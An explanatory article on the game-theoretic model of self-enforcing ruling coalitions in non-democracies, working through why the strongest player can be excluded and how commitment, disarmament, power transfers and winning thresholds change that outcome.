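# Why the strongest contender can be excluded from a self-enforcing ruling coalition

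## What is a self-enforcing ruling coalition?

A ruling coalition is a group of people, factions or states that hold power together and divide the benefits. In one model of how such coalitions form, four players with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 compete for a prize. The three weaker players remove the strongest and share the prize, because no two of them can safely turn on the third.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published the model in 2008 in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, which studies politics without dependable courts or elections. The purges in the Soviet Politburo, the committee at the top of the Communist Party, were one of the cases behind the work. An outcome in which a player loses by being stronger is called a "paradox of power". *Too big to prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase for coalitions whose members settle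 the split only after they have joined forces.

### Power without promises

Each player in the model has a positive number, its power, which may represent guns, money, offices or votes. A player can be a single person or a faction that has settled its internal quarrels and acts as a unit. A coalition's power is the sum of its members' powers. If we name players by their powers, the 3 and the 4 have a combined power of 7. Neither fighting side by side nor mutual suspicion changes this total.

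The players cannot commit, meaning they cannot make promises about future shares or future purges that others can rely on. Boix and Svolik (2009) explain that dictators and their allies have this problem because no independent authority can guarantee that they will divide the spoils as agreed, since an authority strong enough to do so would itself be a check on the dictator. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) contrasts this with democracies, where independent high courts and similar institutions make some promises credible. The model takes the extreme case, in which no promise is credible.

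*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), an earlier draft of the work, gives the example of two players with powers 1 and 10. They cannot make a binding agreement that the weaker player will take the whole prize once they rule together, because the stronger player will then have the power to decide and no reason to honour the deal. A promise not to purge an ally is no more credible, and most of what follows depends on this lack of commitment.

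Since only force is left to settle matters, a group within the current set of players is a winning coalition if its power exceeds a fixed share of those players' total power. This share, the winning threshold α, is at least one half and less than one. When α is one half, the rule is majority rule, with the majority measured by power rather than by number of players. The four players in the example have a total power of 22, so under majority rule a coalition needs more than 11. The players with power 3, 4 and 5 together have 12 and win, while the player with power 10 falls short alone.

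A winning coalition can eliminate everyone outside it. Elimination is permanent, and those eliminated get no share of the prize and no say in later decisions. Acemoglu (2026), in the lecture slides *Introduction to Dynamic Voting and Constitutions*, calls this a "stark" way to represent a changing body of decision-makers. He thinks it describes democratic politics poorly and is closer to deal-making in autocracies. The outcome of a fight is also certain, whereas in Polborn and Polborn's *Power Consolidation* (2025) it is random.

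After an elimination, the threshold is recalculated for the players who remain. The 4 holds just 4 of the 22 units among all four players, but if only it and the 3 are left, it holds 4 of 7, a majority. A player deciding whether to join a purge therefore has to consider who will be strong enough to act next in the smaller group that remains.

Play proceeds in rounds:

1. Chance picks a member of the current group, who proposes a group to keep. The proposal must include the proposer, and it may be the current group unchanged.
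2. The members of the proposed group vote one after another. The proposal passes if those voting yes are a winning coalition within the current group.
3. If a proposal for a smaller group passes, everyone outside it is out, and the survivors begin again at step 1.
4. If a proposal fails, chance picks another member who has not yet proposed in this round.
5. The game ends when the members vote to keep the current group, or when all of them have proposed and failed.

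The group left at the end is the ruling coalition. Each round of elimination very slightly reduces the survivors' payoffs, which gives them a reason to remove everyone they intend to remove in a single round.

### What each player wants

Each member of the ruling coalition gets a share of the prize equal to its own power divided by the coalition's total power. If all four players stayed, the player with power 5 would get 5/22 of the prize, about 23%. In a coalition of the players with powers 3, 4 and 5, it would get 5/12, about 42%.

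Under this rule, every player wants to be in the final group, since any share is better than none. Among the groups that include it, each player prefers the one with the least total power, the lightest coalition, because its own power is then a larger part of the total. Staying in the group takes priority, so a player will not pursue a larger share if doing so leads to its own removal. Players do not care which group rules if they are not in it, so the model excludes revenge and loyalty to friends.

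Acemoglu and colleagues note that proportional sharing could be replaced by any rule that gives stronger members at least as much as weaker ones, with similar results. They also point to studies of parliamentary government in which a party's share of cabinet posts rises in line with its share of seats, a regularity known as Gamson's Law after the sociologist William Gamson. These studies support proportional sharing but provide little evidence about the rest of the set-up, because parliamentary parties bargain under constitutions and are not purged.

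### Why two players cannot share power

Under majority rule, two players with different powers never form a stable pair. If their powers are 3 and 4, the stronger player has more than half of the total of 7, so it can eliminate the weaker one and raise its share from 4/7 to the whole prize. The weaker player cannot resist or bargain, because the stronger player can already take anything the weaker player might offer.

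The player with 4 units of power is in a position of domination because it alone exceeds the winning threshold within the group, so it can remove the player with 3. A player with 49 would be eliminated by one with 51 just as it would by one with 90, because the size of the gap doesn't matter. A higher threshold would protect some pairs. If α were 0.6, the player with 4 would need more than 4.2 of the 7 units, and the player with 3 would be safe.

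Acemoglu and colleagues infer from their model, not from a count of actual juntas, that three-person juntas and councils should be much more common than two-person ones. The inference depends on the allies having no way to hold each other to an agreement.

### Why 3, 4 and 5 hold together

In a group of three players with power 3, 4 and 5, the total is 12, so a winning coalition needs more than 6. No player has that much alone, but every pair does. Each pair also has an apparent motive to remove the third player, because both members would get larger shares if the removals stopped there. The table shows the outcome for the weaker member of each pair.

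| Pair | Power of the pair, out of 12 | Weaker member's share if all three stay | Its share if the pair lasted | What it would really get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 3/12 (25%) | 3/7 (43%) | Nothing: the 4 has 4 of the 7 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 3/12 (25%) | 3/8 (38%) | Nothing: the 5 has 5 of the 8 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 4/12 (33%) | 4/9 (44%) | Nothing: the 5 has 5 of the 9 |

Suppose the member with 4 units of power proposes that it and the member with 3 remove the member with 5. The member with 3 votes no because it can see that the member with 4 would then dominate and remove it as well. The proposal fails because it has only 4 units of support and needs more than 6.

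The 5 also can't win over the 3, because the 3 would be eliminated next. The 4 refuses as well, since the 5 would eliminate it, even though the 4 was the stronger member of the first pairing. That leaves the 5 with only its own 5 units, which is again too few.

All three therefore stay, each protected by another player's fear. The 5 is safe because the 3 fears being left alone with the 4, and the 4 is safe because the 3 equally fears being left alone with the 5. The 3, though the weakest, is safe because the 4 fears being left alone with the 5. The players don't need trust or goodwill for this to hold, but each must think one purge ahead.

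The same reasoning covers any three players of unequal power under majority rule. If the strongest has more power than the other two combined, it takes everything, as an 8 would beside a 3 and a 4. Otherwise the three form a stable coalition, even though any two of them could win without the third. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast this with the political scientist William Riker's 1962 argument that coalitions tend to shrink to the minimum needed to win. Members of the trio would like to shrink it, but in any pair the stronger member could take everything from the weaker, so the weaker has reason to refuse.

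### The general definition

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both winning within it and itself self-enforcing. The definition refers to itself, but it is not circular, because testing a coalition depends only on smaller groups. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, likewise starts with single players and works up to larger groups. A single player is self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to remove. A pair of unequal players is not, since the stronger one is a winning group of one. The trio of 3, 4 and 5 is self-enforcing, because the only smaller winning groups in it are pairs, and none of those pairs is self-enforcing. The full set of 3, 4, 5 and 10 is not self-enforcing, because that trio is a winning group within it.

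A group can thus be stable solely because the smaller groups inside it are unstable. Conversely, as Acemoglu stresses, a small group that is stable and strong enough to win undermines every larger group that contains it. To judge whether an alliance will last, one therefore has to work out which of the groups inside it could survive on their own. Knowing how evenly matched the allies are or how much they gain by cooperating is not enough.

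If the initial players are already self-enforcing, they are the ruling coalition and nobody is eliminated. If they are not, at least one smaller group is both winning and self-enforcing, and if there are several, the one with the least total power becomes the ruling coalition. Any two winning coalitions share at least one member, since each holds more than half of the power. The shared members get a larger share in the less powerful coalition, so they vote against the more powerful one, and its other members don't have enough power to approve it without them. The game then ends after at most one round of eliminations, no matter which player is randomly chosen to propose first.

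Acemoglu and colleagues derive the same group in two other ways. The first requires that the chosen group have enough power to win, that it be self-enforcing, and that no group with less total power meet both requirements. The second uses cooperative game theory to analyze what groups can secure for themselves, without modeling the order of moves. The agreement among the three approaches is good evidence that the result does not depend on who makes the first proposal or how the votes are taken, but it is not evidence for the assumptions they share, above all the absence of commitment.

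### Ties

For simplicity, the model also assumes that no two coalitions have exactly the same power and that no coalition falls exactly on the threshold. The example satisfies this assumption. Its four players can form fifteen coalitions, and with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, all fifteen totals are different.

Without the assumption, the predictions can be odd or fail to single out one outcome. If two players have power 4 each, neither can remove the other because neither has more than half the total, and Acemoglu and colleagues count such a pair as self-enforcing. If a player with 5 joins them, the two 4s can remove that player and safely stop there. But if one of the 4s has 4.1 instead, all three players stay. With three exactly equal players, any two could remove the third and then hold together, and the model does not determine which two.

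Egorov and Sonin instead call a tied group stable if it remains stable after almost any tiny random change in its members' powers. By that test, a group of equal players is stable only when its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on), so three equal players are stable but two are not.

The assumption that there are no exact ties is mild. If powers are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance of a tie is zero, and the slightest change in one side's power would break one. Without ties, a self-enforcing coalition remains self-enforcing when its members' powers change slightly, so a coalition with powers of 3, 4 and 5 is stable even if those figures are slightly off. The assumption is less safe when power comes in whole units, such as committee seats, because two sides can then be exactly equal.

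## Exactly when is the strongest player left out?

Under majority rule, the strongest of three players with unequal power always belongs to the ruling coalition. With four players, the strongest can be excluded, and the exact condition is short enough to derive in full.

### The rule for four players

The players A, B, C and D have powers a < b < c < d, so D is the strongest. Majority rule applies, and there are no ties.

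If d is greater than a + b + c, D has a majority alone and removes the other three.

If instead d is less than a + b + c, no single player can win. Some pairs can, but no pair lasts, so the ruling coalition must be a trio or all four players.

Every trio has a majority in this case, because A, B and C together outweigh D by assumption, and a trio that includes D leaves out only one player, who is weaker than D. The outcome therefore depends on which trios would last. A trio lasts if its strongest member has less power than the other two combined.

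A, B and C are the weakest of the four possible trios, since each of the others replaces one of them with D, the strongest player. If A, B and C can hold together, they rule and D gets nothing.

If A, B and C can't stay together as a coalition, D is safe. A and B know that C would dominate them once D was gone, so neither will vote to remove D. Every other coalition that could rule includes D.

The other three players therefore remove the strongest exactly when both of these conditions hold:

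- c < a + b, so that the three can live with one another afterwards;
- d < a + b + c, so that they are strong enough to do it.

With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the conditions are 5 < 7 and 10 < 12, and the 10 goes.

Only the second condition includes d, and it sets only an upper limit. If D lacks a majority, the size of its lead doesn't affect whether it survives. Players with 3, 4 and 5 units of power would remove a player with 5.1 units or one with 11.9.

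The strongest player is most at risk when its lead is small. If d is less than twice a, both conditions hold, because c < d < 2a < a + b. So in any group of four, the strongest player is excluded whenever it has less than twice the power of the weakest. Among players with 10, 11, 12 and 14 units of power, the player with 14 is excluded, although it has about 30% of the total and leads its nearest rival by two units.

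How often the strongest player is left out depends on how power tends to be distributed. If every way of dividing a fixed total among four players is equally likely, integrating the two conditions over all those divisions gives a probability of 5/24, or about 21%, that the others remove the strongest player. The strongest player rules alone in half of the cases and shares power with some or all of the others in the remaining 29%. On this assumption, being the strongest is usually an advantage, though sometimes ruinous. But many of these divisions are very lopsided, and a junta of near equals is much more likely to meet both conditions.

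### One player's payoff as its power grows

We can also see how the rule affects a single player by adding one with power x to three players whose powers stay fixed at 3, 4 and 5, then comparing what the added player gets at different values of x.

| Power x | Who rules | What the player with power x gets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 3, 4 and 5 | Nothing |
| Between 1 and 5 | 3, 4 and x | x/(7 + x), rising from 12.5% to about 42% |
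| Between 5 and 12 | 3, 4 and 5 | Nothing |
| Above 12 | x alone | Everything |

If the newcomer's strength is below 1, the 4 outweighs the newcomer and the 3 together. The 3 wouldn't be safe in a trio with the newcomer and the 4, so it stays with the 4 and the 5.

Once x passes 1, the 3, the 4 and the newcomer can form a stable coalition with less total power than the trio of 3, 4 and 5. They exclude the 5, the strongest of the four players. Between 1 and 5, the newcomer's share of the prize rises with x. It gets 2/9 of the prize (22%) when x is 2 and 41% when x is 4.9.

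Once x exceeds 5, the newcomer's payoff drops to zero. The 3 and the 4 need a third partner, and they choose the 5 over the newcomer because the 5 takes less of the prize. If x is 6, for instance, the 3 gets 3/12 (25%) in a coalition with the 4 and the 5, but 3/13 (23%) if the newcomer replaces the 5. The 4 also gets a larger share with the 5.

A player that has just entered the losing range at 5 needs 7 more units to get out at the top, as much power as the 3 and the 4 have combined. In general, when the other three can hold together, the losing range runs from c to a + b + c, so its width is a + b. Within the range, more power doesn't help the player unless it carries the player past the top. With 11.9 units, the player has 49.8% of all the power but gets none of the prize, while with 12.1 it gets the whole prize.

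The table compares different starting positions rather than one player gaining power over time, because the model fixes each player's power before play begins. It does show that a player with 8 units among these players would be better off with 4, if it could credibly give away the rest.

### When the others cannot hold together

If the other three instead have powers of 2, 4 and 7, the first condition fails because 7 is greater than 2 and 4 combined. A fourth player with power above 7 therefore always keeps its place.

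| Power x | Who rules | What the player with power x gets |
|---|---|---|
| Between 7 and 9 | 2, 7 and x | x/(9 + x), from 44% to 50% |
| Between 9 and 11 | 4, 7 and x | x/(11 + x), from 45% to 50% |
| Between 11 and 13 | All four | x/(13 + x), from 46% to 50% |
| Above 13 | x alone | Everything |

The players with power 2 and 4 could join the player with power 7 to remove the player with power x whenever x is below 13. They refuse because the player with power 7 would then remove them.

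The strongest player's share still drops at some points as its power grows. It is close to 50% just below a power of 9 and about 45% just above. Above 9, the player outweighs the 2 and the 7 together and would dominate that trio, so the 7 no longer agrees to remove the 4. The lightest coalition that lasts now includes the 4 instead of the 2. The same thing happens at 11, when the strongest player outgrows the 4 and the 7 together and only the full group lasts. Each time, the strongest player's share falls by about five points, but it stays in the coalition.

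Rank is a poor guide to who else survives. When x is 8, the player with power 2 is in the ruling coalition and gets about 12% of the prize, while the player with power 4 gets nothing.

A strong rival in second place protects the strongest player here. In the earlier group of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the 10 gets nothing. If the 5 becomes an 8, it outweighs the 3 and the 4 combined, so they need the 10 to contain it. The ruling coalition becomes the 3, the 8 and the 10, and the 10 gets 10/21 of the prize, about 48%. The rival's share falls slightly, from 5/12 (42%) to 8/21 (38%).

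Conversely, a leader who weakens its closest competitor may remove the only thing that kept the smaller players from uniting. If the 8 shrinks to 6, it is weaker than the 3 and 4 combined, so the three can trust one another, and they exclude the 10 again.

### Larger groups

With five or more players, the two conditions are no longer enough. Stable groups of several sizes can exist side by side, so finding the ruling coalition requires working up from the smallest groups. The number of players can also determine whether the strongest is excluded. Four near equals remove their strongest member, but seven keep theirs because no three of them have a majority, and any group of four, five or six contains a trio that could safely remove the rest.

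Acemoglu and colleagues have one result for any number of players, Proposition 6. It applies under majority rule when the strongest player has less power than all the others combined, but more than all the others combined not counting the weakest. In that case, either everyone stays in the ruling coalition or the strongest player is excluded.

A group that contains the strongest player and at least one other, but leaves somebody out, is not self-enforcing. The strongest player's partners have the most combined power when only the weakest player is left out, and even then the strongest player outweighs them combined and could remove them all. The strongest player alone would be stable, but it lacks the majority it would need to remove everyone else. The full group is therefore the only coalition that could both rule and include the strongest player. If the full group isn't self-enforcing,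 the ruling coalition must exclude the strongest player.

The proposition covers a narrow range of power for the strongest player, exactly as wide as the power of the weakest player. When the other players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the range runs from 9 to 12. The proposition doesn't determine which of the two outcomes occurs. That depends on whether the other players include a group that can both win and last.

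Polborn and Polborn give an example in which the strongest player is not left out, with four players whose powers are 3, 7, 11 and 20. The 20 is in the range between the combined power of the 7 and the 11, which is 18, and that of all three other players, which is 21. If the group loses any of the other three, the 20 can eliminate everyone else. If it loses the 20, the 11 can eliminate the 3 and the 7. Every possible purge therefore ends with one player ruling alone, so nobody can find enough partners to start one. All four stay, and the 20 gets 20/41 of the prize, about 49%.

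The weakest player decides a great deal in this example. Keep the 7, the 11 and the 20 as they are, and vary the fourth player:

- With less than 2 units, it can't help the others to outweigh the 20, and the 20 takes everything.
- With between 2 and 4 units, all four players stay.
- With more than 4 units, it and the 7 together outweigh the 11. The three can then hold together, and they remove the 20 if it still falls short of a majority.

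If the player with power 3 had power 5 instead, the player with power 20 would get nothing rather than almost half of the prize, though its own power and rank would be unchanged.

In a group of four, the strongest player never loses its place by becoming stronger, because its own power doesn't enter the condition on whether the others can hold together. In a larger group, the strongest player can lose its place this way, as Acemoglu and colleagues prove in the second part of their Proposition 5. In their example, the other players have 2, 10, 15 and 20 units of power. A top player with 21 units is in the ruling coalition, but one with 40 is not.

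This happens because the 20 can choose between two stable trios. One is the 10, the 15 and the 20, which total 45. The other is the 2, the 20 and the top player, which total 43 when the top player is 21. The 20 would get 20/45 of the prize (44%) in the first trio and 20/43 (47%) in the second, so it sides with the top player, who gets 49%.

That arrangement breaks down when the top player's power exceeds 22, because it would then outweigh the 2 and the 20 together and dominate them. Every other group it could join is heavier than 45, the combined power of the 10, the 15 and the 20, so the 20 joins the 10 and the 15 instead. A top player with power 40 therefore gets no share of the prize, despite holding 46% of all the power.

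The top player gets back into the ruling coalition before it has a majority. Above 43, the 10, the 15 and the 20 can't remove it without the 2. The 2 won't help, because the other three would then no longer need it and could safely remove it next. So between 43 and 47 all five players stay, and the top player gets between 48% and 50%. Above 47 it rules alone. As its power rises from just over 20, the top player is in the ruling coalition, then out, then in again, and finally the only member.

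### Two meanings of "paradox of power"

As used so far, the paradox of power means that a player can end up worse off by becoming stronger while everyone else's power stays the same. In the mild form, the player stays in the ruling coalition but gets a smaller share, as happens when the strongest player's power rises above 9 and the other players have powers of 2, 4 and 7. In the severe form, the player loses everything.

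Ke and colleagues connect the idea to Acemoglu and colleagues' result and to the chairman paradox, which Robin Farquharson described in 1969. A committee chairman with a tie-breaking vote may be less likely to get the outcome he prefers, because the other members anticipate his vote and cast theirs so that no tie arises. No one removes the chairman, but the cause is similar, since the others foresee his advantage and act to keep him from using it.

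The phrase "paradox of power" has an older, different meaning. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, used it for the observation that poorer or smaller contenders often gain ground on richer or larger ones. Each side can use its resources either to produce things or to fight over what both sides have produced, and he argues that the poorer side has good reason to put relatively more into fighting. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) cite Vietnam as a notable case of a small nation defeating a larger one. Hirshleifer also uses the idea to explain why politics redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

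Hirshleifer's paradox concerns the gap between two rivals. It needs no third player or coalition, and it doesn't imply that the richer side would do better if it were poorer. In the coalition model, power is fixed and nobody can fight harder than anyone else. The strongest player loses because weaker players combine against it, and it could have done better with less power. A small country that wears down a large one through greater effort is therefore an example of his paradox, but not evidence that coalitions exclude their strongest candidates.

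The two effects also depend in opposite ways on decisiveness, meaning how surely the stronger side wins a fight. Hirshleifer finds that when conflict is decisive enough, the richer side pulls ahead and his paradox disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues assume complete decisiveness, so their strongest player, which lacks a majority, has no chance of surviving a fight against a coalition that outweighs it.

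## Can the strongest player promise, pay or disarm its way in?

When four players have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest gets nothing, although it has more to offer a partner than anyone else does and would have a majority with any one of the other three. It might promise that partner a generous share, destroy some of its own power so that the others can accept it, or give some of its power to a rival. The basic model rules out all three because it fixes each player's power in advance and does not allow binding promises.

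### Promises

Suppose a court could enforce contracts among the four players. The 3 expects 25% of the prize from its coalition with the 4 and the 5. The 10 could offer the 3 a contract for 26%, and together they would have 13 of the 22 units, enough to remove the other two. The 10 would keep 74%, so both would gain.

Without the court, the 3 refuses at any price, because the 10 would have 10 of the remaining 13 units and could remove the 3 next. If the 10 had private wealth and paid the 3 before the vote, the 3 could keep the money and still vote with the 4 and the 5. Someone both sides trust would have to hold the payment until the vote was over, and that person would already be an outside enforcer.

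Enforceable contracts would give the 10 a chance of getting in, but no guarantee. The 4 and the 5 would get nothing under the 10's deal with the 3, so they would outbid it, perhaps by offering the 3 a 30% share and splitting the other 70% between themselves. The 10 could then raise its offer or turn to the 4 instead. The bidding has no end, because some winning group can improve on every possible division. A division would be stable only if the 3, the 4 and the 5 together held the whole prize, since otherwise they would combine to take the rest. The same is true of the 10 and the 3, and of the 10 and the 4. No division meets all three conditions.

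There is one set of asking prices at which nobody can be tempted away: two thirds of the prize for the 10 and one third for each of the others. No winning group can then pay all its members more than they ask. But the four prices add up to five thirds of the prize, so someone always goes unpaid and has a reason to ask for less.

A weaker kind of commitment doesn't help the 10. In their 2006 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues let players merge into a permanent party before the contest, which amounts to a binding promise never to purge one another, but shares still follow power. The winning coalition with the least total power then always rules. Here that is still the 3, the 4 and the 5, with 12 units of power against 13 for the 10 and the 3. The 3 would get a 23% share beside the 10 and 25% without it. To get in, the 10 must be able to make binding promises about shares as well as purges, although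 its opening offer needs to raise the 3's share by only about two percentage points.

Binding promises can even hurt a strong player who was safe without them. When only the 3, the 4 and the 5 are present, the 5 survives because the 3 is afraid to be left alone with the 4. If the 3 and the 4 can merge, the 3 no longer has that fear, and together they remove the 5.

The economist Roger Myerson argues in *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that a leader can recruit more support by organising supporters into a court that could bring him down if he cheated one of them. This remedy works poorly for the 10. The 3 can't punish it, and neither can the 4 and the 5 together, who have only 9 units. All three together could, but they do better by removing the 10 than by supervising it.

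Even enforceable payments can fail for another reason when the players are states. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2006) study two countries that can pay each other to keep the peace. If treaties are enforceable and each country's decision-makers face the same balance of risk and gain as the country as a whole, one side is always willing to make a payment that avoids war. If the decision-makers stand to gain more or lose less from war than their country does, war can follow, and in some cases no payment prevents it. The coalition model leaves out this problem because it treats each faction as a single player.

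### Disarming

The player with 10 units of power could also destroy 5.1 of them before the contest. With the remaining 4.9, it would rule with the players who have 3 and 4 units and get about 41% of the prize.

The player with 5 units is now the strongest of the four, and the others remove it, although its own power hasn't changed and it would otherwise have had 42% of the prize. It now has the same reason to disarm. If it cuts itself to 4.8, it takes the place of the player with 4.9, again for about 41%. That player can respond by going to 4.7. Once both have dropped below 4, the player with 4 units is the strongest and has to disarm too. Each step reduces a player's share only slightly, because shares depend on relative power, and the model sets no minimum level of power, so the advantage goes to whoever can disarm last.

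Exact equality would stop the race. If the 10 cuts itself to 5, it and the 5 together hold a majority, 10 of the 17 remaining units, and neither can remove the other. Each gets half of the prize, which is better for both than any trio. If either one cut further, its partner would dominate it. The 3 and the 4 cannot break up the pair by disarming themselves, because any trio lighter than the pair would contain a 5 that outweighs the other two members combined.

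This escape depends on measuring power precisely. If the former 10 kept 5.01 units, it would dominate the 5, which would therefore go back to the 3 and the 4. With 4.99 it would miss the equal pairing but still get about 42% in a trio, so cutting slightly too much is safer than cutting slightly too little. By Egorov and Sonin's test for tied groups, the pair isn't stable at all. The assumption that there are no ties also matters more here, because players who choose their own power may aim for a tie.

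Disarming works only if the others can see it and the player can't undo it. Suppose the 10 hides its surplus, or can rebuild it after the 5 has gone. It then has 10 units against a combined 7 for the 3 and the 4, and removes them both, so they should refuse to join any player whose cuts they can't check.

The 3 and the 4 don't need a perfect inspection, however, because their trio with the former 10 holds as long as the former 10 has less than 7 units. If it declared 4.9 units and hid another 2, the 3's share would fall from about 25% to 22%, but its place would be safe. A hidden reserve of 2.2 units would bring the former 10 to 7.1, enough to eliminate both partners. The 10 must also disarm before the first vote, while it still has power to give up.

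In the 2006 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether players would want to relinquish power, for instance by giving up their guns before a political decision. The result they prove is about redistributing power, not destroying it. It applies when the lightest winning coalition can't hold together under majority rule. Its members can then rearrange power so that they rule with one outsider, who gets almost nothing, and each member does better than before. The proposition describes a redistribution among the members, but the proof also lets them divide up what outsiders hold, so the result is closer to plunder than to disarmament. It doesn't help the 10, because the lightest winning coalition here, made up of the 3, the 4 and the 5, already holds together.

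Players destroy their own power in the model in Fan (2023), *Elite Persistence, Power Struggles, and Coalition Dynamics*. Fan finds that this "burning power" lets a group of insiders commit to a smaller ruling circle, much as the 10 and the 5 could by making themselves equal. It also lets outsiders give up power in advance, so that the insiders have no reason to overturn the existing arrangement. The weak survive this way, but power becomes more concentrated.

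Self-disarmament thus tends to entrench strong insiders in Fan's model, whereas in the four-player example it protects the strongest player from a union of weaker ones. Fan's dissertation, *Essays of Game Theory and Its Applications in Political Economy*, presents the same theory and connects it with the "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that a small elite ends up in charge of any organisation. Power often ends up in fewer hands, whichever way it shifts at first. Fan also finds that the elite's hold loosens when the weak are productive or there is an outside threat. An external arbitrator doesn't loosen it, a result he calls surprising.

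### Paying with power

Players can sometimes transfer power to one another. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) gives the examples of countries that support their allies to keep them loyal and effective, and of firms that transfer patents to other firms to help them against a shared rival. Such a transfer needs no promise about the future, because the recipient gets the power immediately.

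The effect of a transfer depends on who receives it. If the 10 gives 5.1 units to the 3, the 3 becomes the strongest of the four, with 8.1. The other three can form a self-enforcing coalition, and they remove it. The former 10 gets 35% of the prize, and the 3 gets nothing.

A gift from the 10 to the 5 can benefit both. The table shows what happens if the 10 makes one irrevocable gift before the first vote and the rest of the model is unchanged.

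| Units given to the 5 | New powers of the 5 and the 10 | Who rules | Share of the former 5 | Share of the former 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 42% | Nothing |
| 1 | 6 and 9 | 3, 4 and 6 | 46% | Nothing |
| 2.2 | 7.2 and 7.8 | 3, 7.2 and 7.8 | 40% | 43% |
| 2.6 | 7.6 and 7.4 | 3, 7.4 and 7.6 | 42.2% | 41.1% |
| 3.5 | 8.5 and 6.5 | 3, 4 and 6.5 | Nothing | 48% |

A small gift to the 5 does not protect the 10. If the 5 receives one unit, it is still weaker than the 10 and weaker than the 3 and the 4 combined, and it joins the two small players in removing the 10. Once the 5 has more than 7 units, it outweighs the 3 and the 4 combined, and they need the 10 to contain it. The 10 therefore has to hand over more than 2 units at once, since the 5 could accept a first instalment and then help remove the 10.

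The 5 would accept a gift of between 2.5 and 3 units from the 10, because its share then rises above the 41.7% it already expects. A gift of more than 3 units would make the 5 the strongest player and leave the former 10 weak enough for the 3 and the 4 to accept as a partner, so the three of them would remove the 5 instead. The 5 therefore has a reason not to ask for more than 3 units. Under the bargain, the 3's share falls from 25% to 17%, and the 4 loses its place. The 4 could regain a place by cutting itself to just below 3 units and replacing the 3, but neither of them can now dislodge the two larger players by disarming alone.

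*Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) models a system in which resources can move freely between states but no higher authority enforces agreements. Each state tries to maximise its holdings of a divisible resource that also measures its strength in war. A winning coalition can take part of a victim's holdings without destroying it. Polborn and Polborn point out that this system is stable only if one state holds exactly half of all resources. The others combined can't then defeat it, and they won't help it gain more, because with slightly over half it could take everything.

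In the four-player example, half of the total is 11 units. If the 3, the 4 and the 5 threaten the 10, it can give 6 units to the 5, which then has 11. The 5 gains by switching sides, since it would have had only 42% of the total after dividing the 10's resources with the other two. The former 10 survives with 4 units, or 18% of the total. A smaller state under threat can protect itself by giving just one unit to the 10. The strongest player is therefore the obvious one to appease when another state is threatened, but it loses much of its power when it is the target. Niou and Ordeshook conclude that a balance of power can preserve the sovereignty of every state, though they compare their abstract world to the frictionless planes of elementary physics.

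In *Pillage and property* (2006), the economist James Jordan replaces the sequence of moves with a general rule. A group can always rob a less powerful group without losing anything, and those who neither gain nor lose stay out of the fight. When wealth is the only source of power, a division is stable if one player has everything, or if each player with any wealth has a share of a half, a quarter, an eighth or a further halving of the total.

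A division of wealth into a half, a quarter and a quarter shows why such arrangements last. The richest player could rob either of the others if that player stood alone. But the player it spared would be the next target, with nobody left to help, and so sides with the victim. Together the two quarters equal the half, and an attack fails when the sides are equal. As in the elimination model, the first target is safe because another player fears a later attack.

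Several of these divisions can be reached from 3, 4, 5 and 10. The 10, the 5 and the 4 can take everything from the 3 and finish with 11, 5.5 and 5.5 units. The three weaker players can take power from the 10 until all four have 5.5. They can also take everything from the 10, leaving the 5 with 11 units and the other two with 5.5 each. All three outcomes are stable, and Jordan's theory doesn't determine which one will occur. So when players can transfer power, the 10 is no longer certain to be excluded, though it still isn't guaranteed a place.

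## Does the result hold under other rules of power?

The 10 can get into the ruling coalition under different rules, even if nobody's power changes. The basic model assumes that a bare majority is enough for a purge, that losers never get another say, that winners grow no stronger, that shares follow power and that players are patient. When these assumptions are changed one at a time, with the outcome of fights still certain, whether the strongest player gets in depends on which one is changed.

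### A threshold above one half

Some contests take more than a bare majority to win, for instance because defenders hold strong positions or a party's rules require 60% for an expulsion. If four players have 3, 4, 5 and 10 units of power, a 60% threshold requires a coalition to have more than 13.2 of the 22 units. The three weaker players have only 12 together, so they can no longer remove the strongest.

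The contender with 10 units of power could win with the 4 alone or the 5 alone. Neither pair would last, because the 10 holds more than 60% of the power in both and would remove its partner. A coalition of the 3, the 4 and the 10 would last. Their total is 17, so the 10 would need more than 10.2 units to remove both partners. The 4 won't help it remove the 3, since the 4 would be removed next. This coalition rules because it has the least total power of any that can both win and last. The 10 gets 10/17 of the prize, about 59%, and the 5 gets nothing.

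A much smaller rise in the threshold would also have saved the 10.

| Winning threshold | Who rules | What the 10 gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 54.5% | 3, 4 and 5 | Nothing |
| 54.6% to 55.5% | 4, 5 and 10 | 53% |
| 55.6% to 58.8% | 3, 5 and 10 | 56% |
| 58.9% to 66.6% | 3, 4 and 10 | 59% |

The weak trio holds 12/22 of the power, or 54.5%, and can no longer purge the 10 once the threshold reaches that figure. In general, when the threshold is α, nobody can remove a player who holds at least 1 − α of all the power. That is 40% under a 60% rule and one third under a two-thirds rule. As the threshold rises further, weaker players can also safely ally with the 10, because it needs a larger lead to dominate them. It can then rule in a coalition with less total power and take a larger share.

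Near equals benefit from a higher threshold for a different reason. Under majority rule, if four players have 10, 11, 12 and 14 units of power, the three weakest remove the strongest. Under a 60% rule, any three could still remove the fourth, but two of those three would then have enough power to remove the third. Neither of the last two could remove the other, since each would hold less than 60% of their combined power. Whoever expects to be removed second therefore refuses to join in removing the first, and all four stay. The strongest player gets about 30% of the prize instead of nothing.

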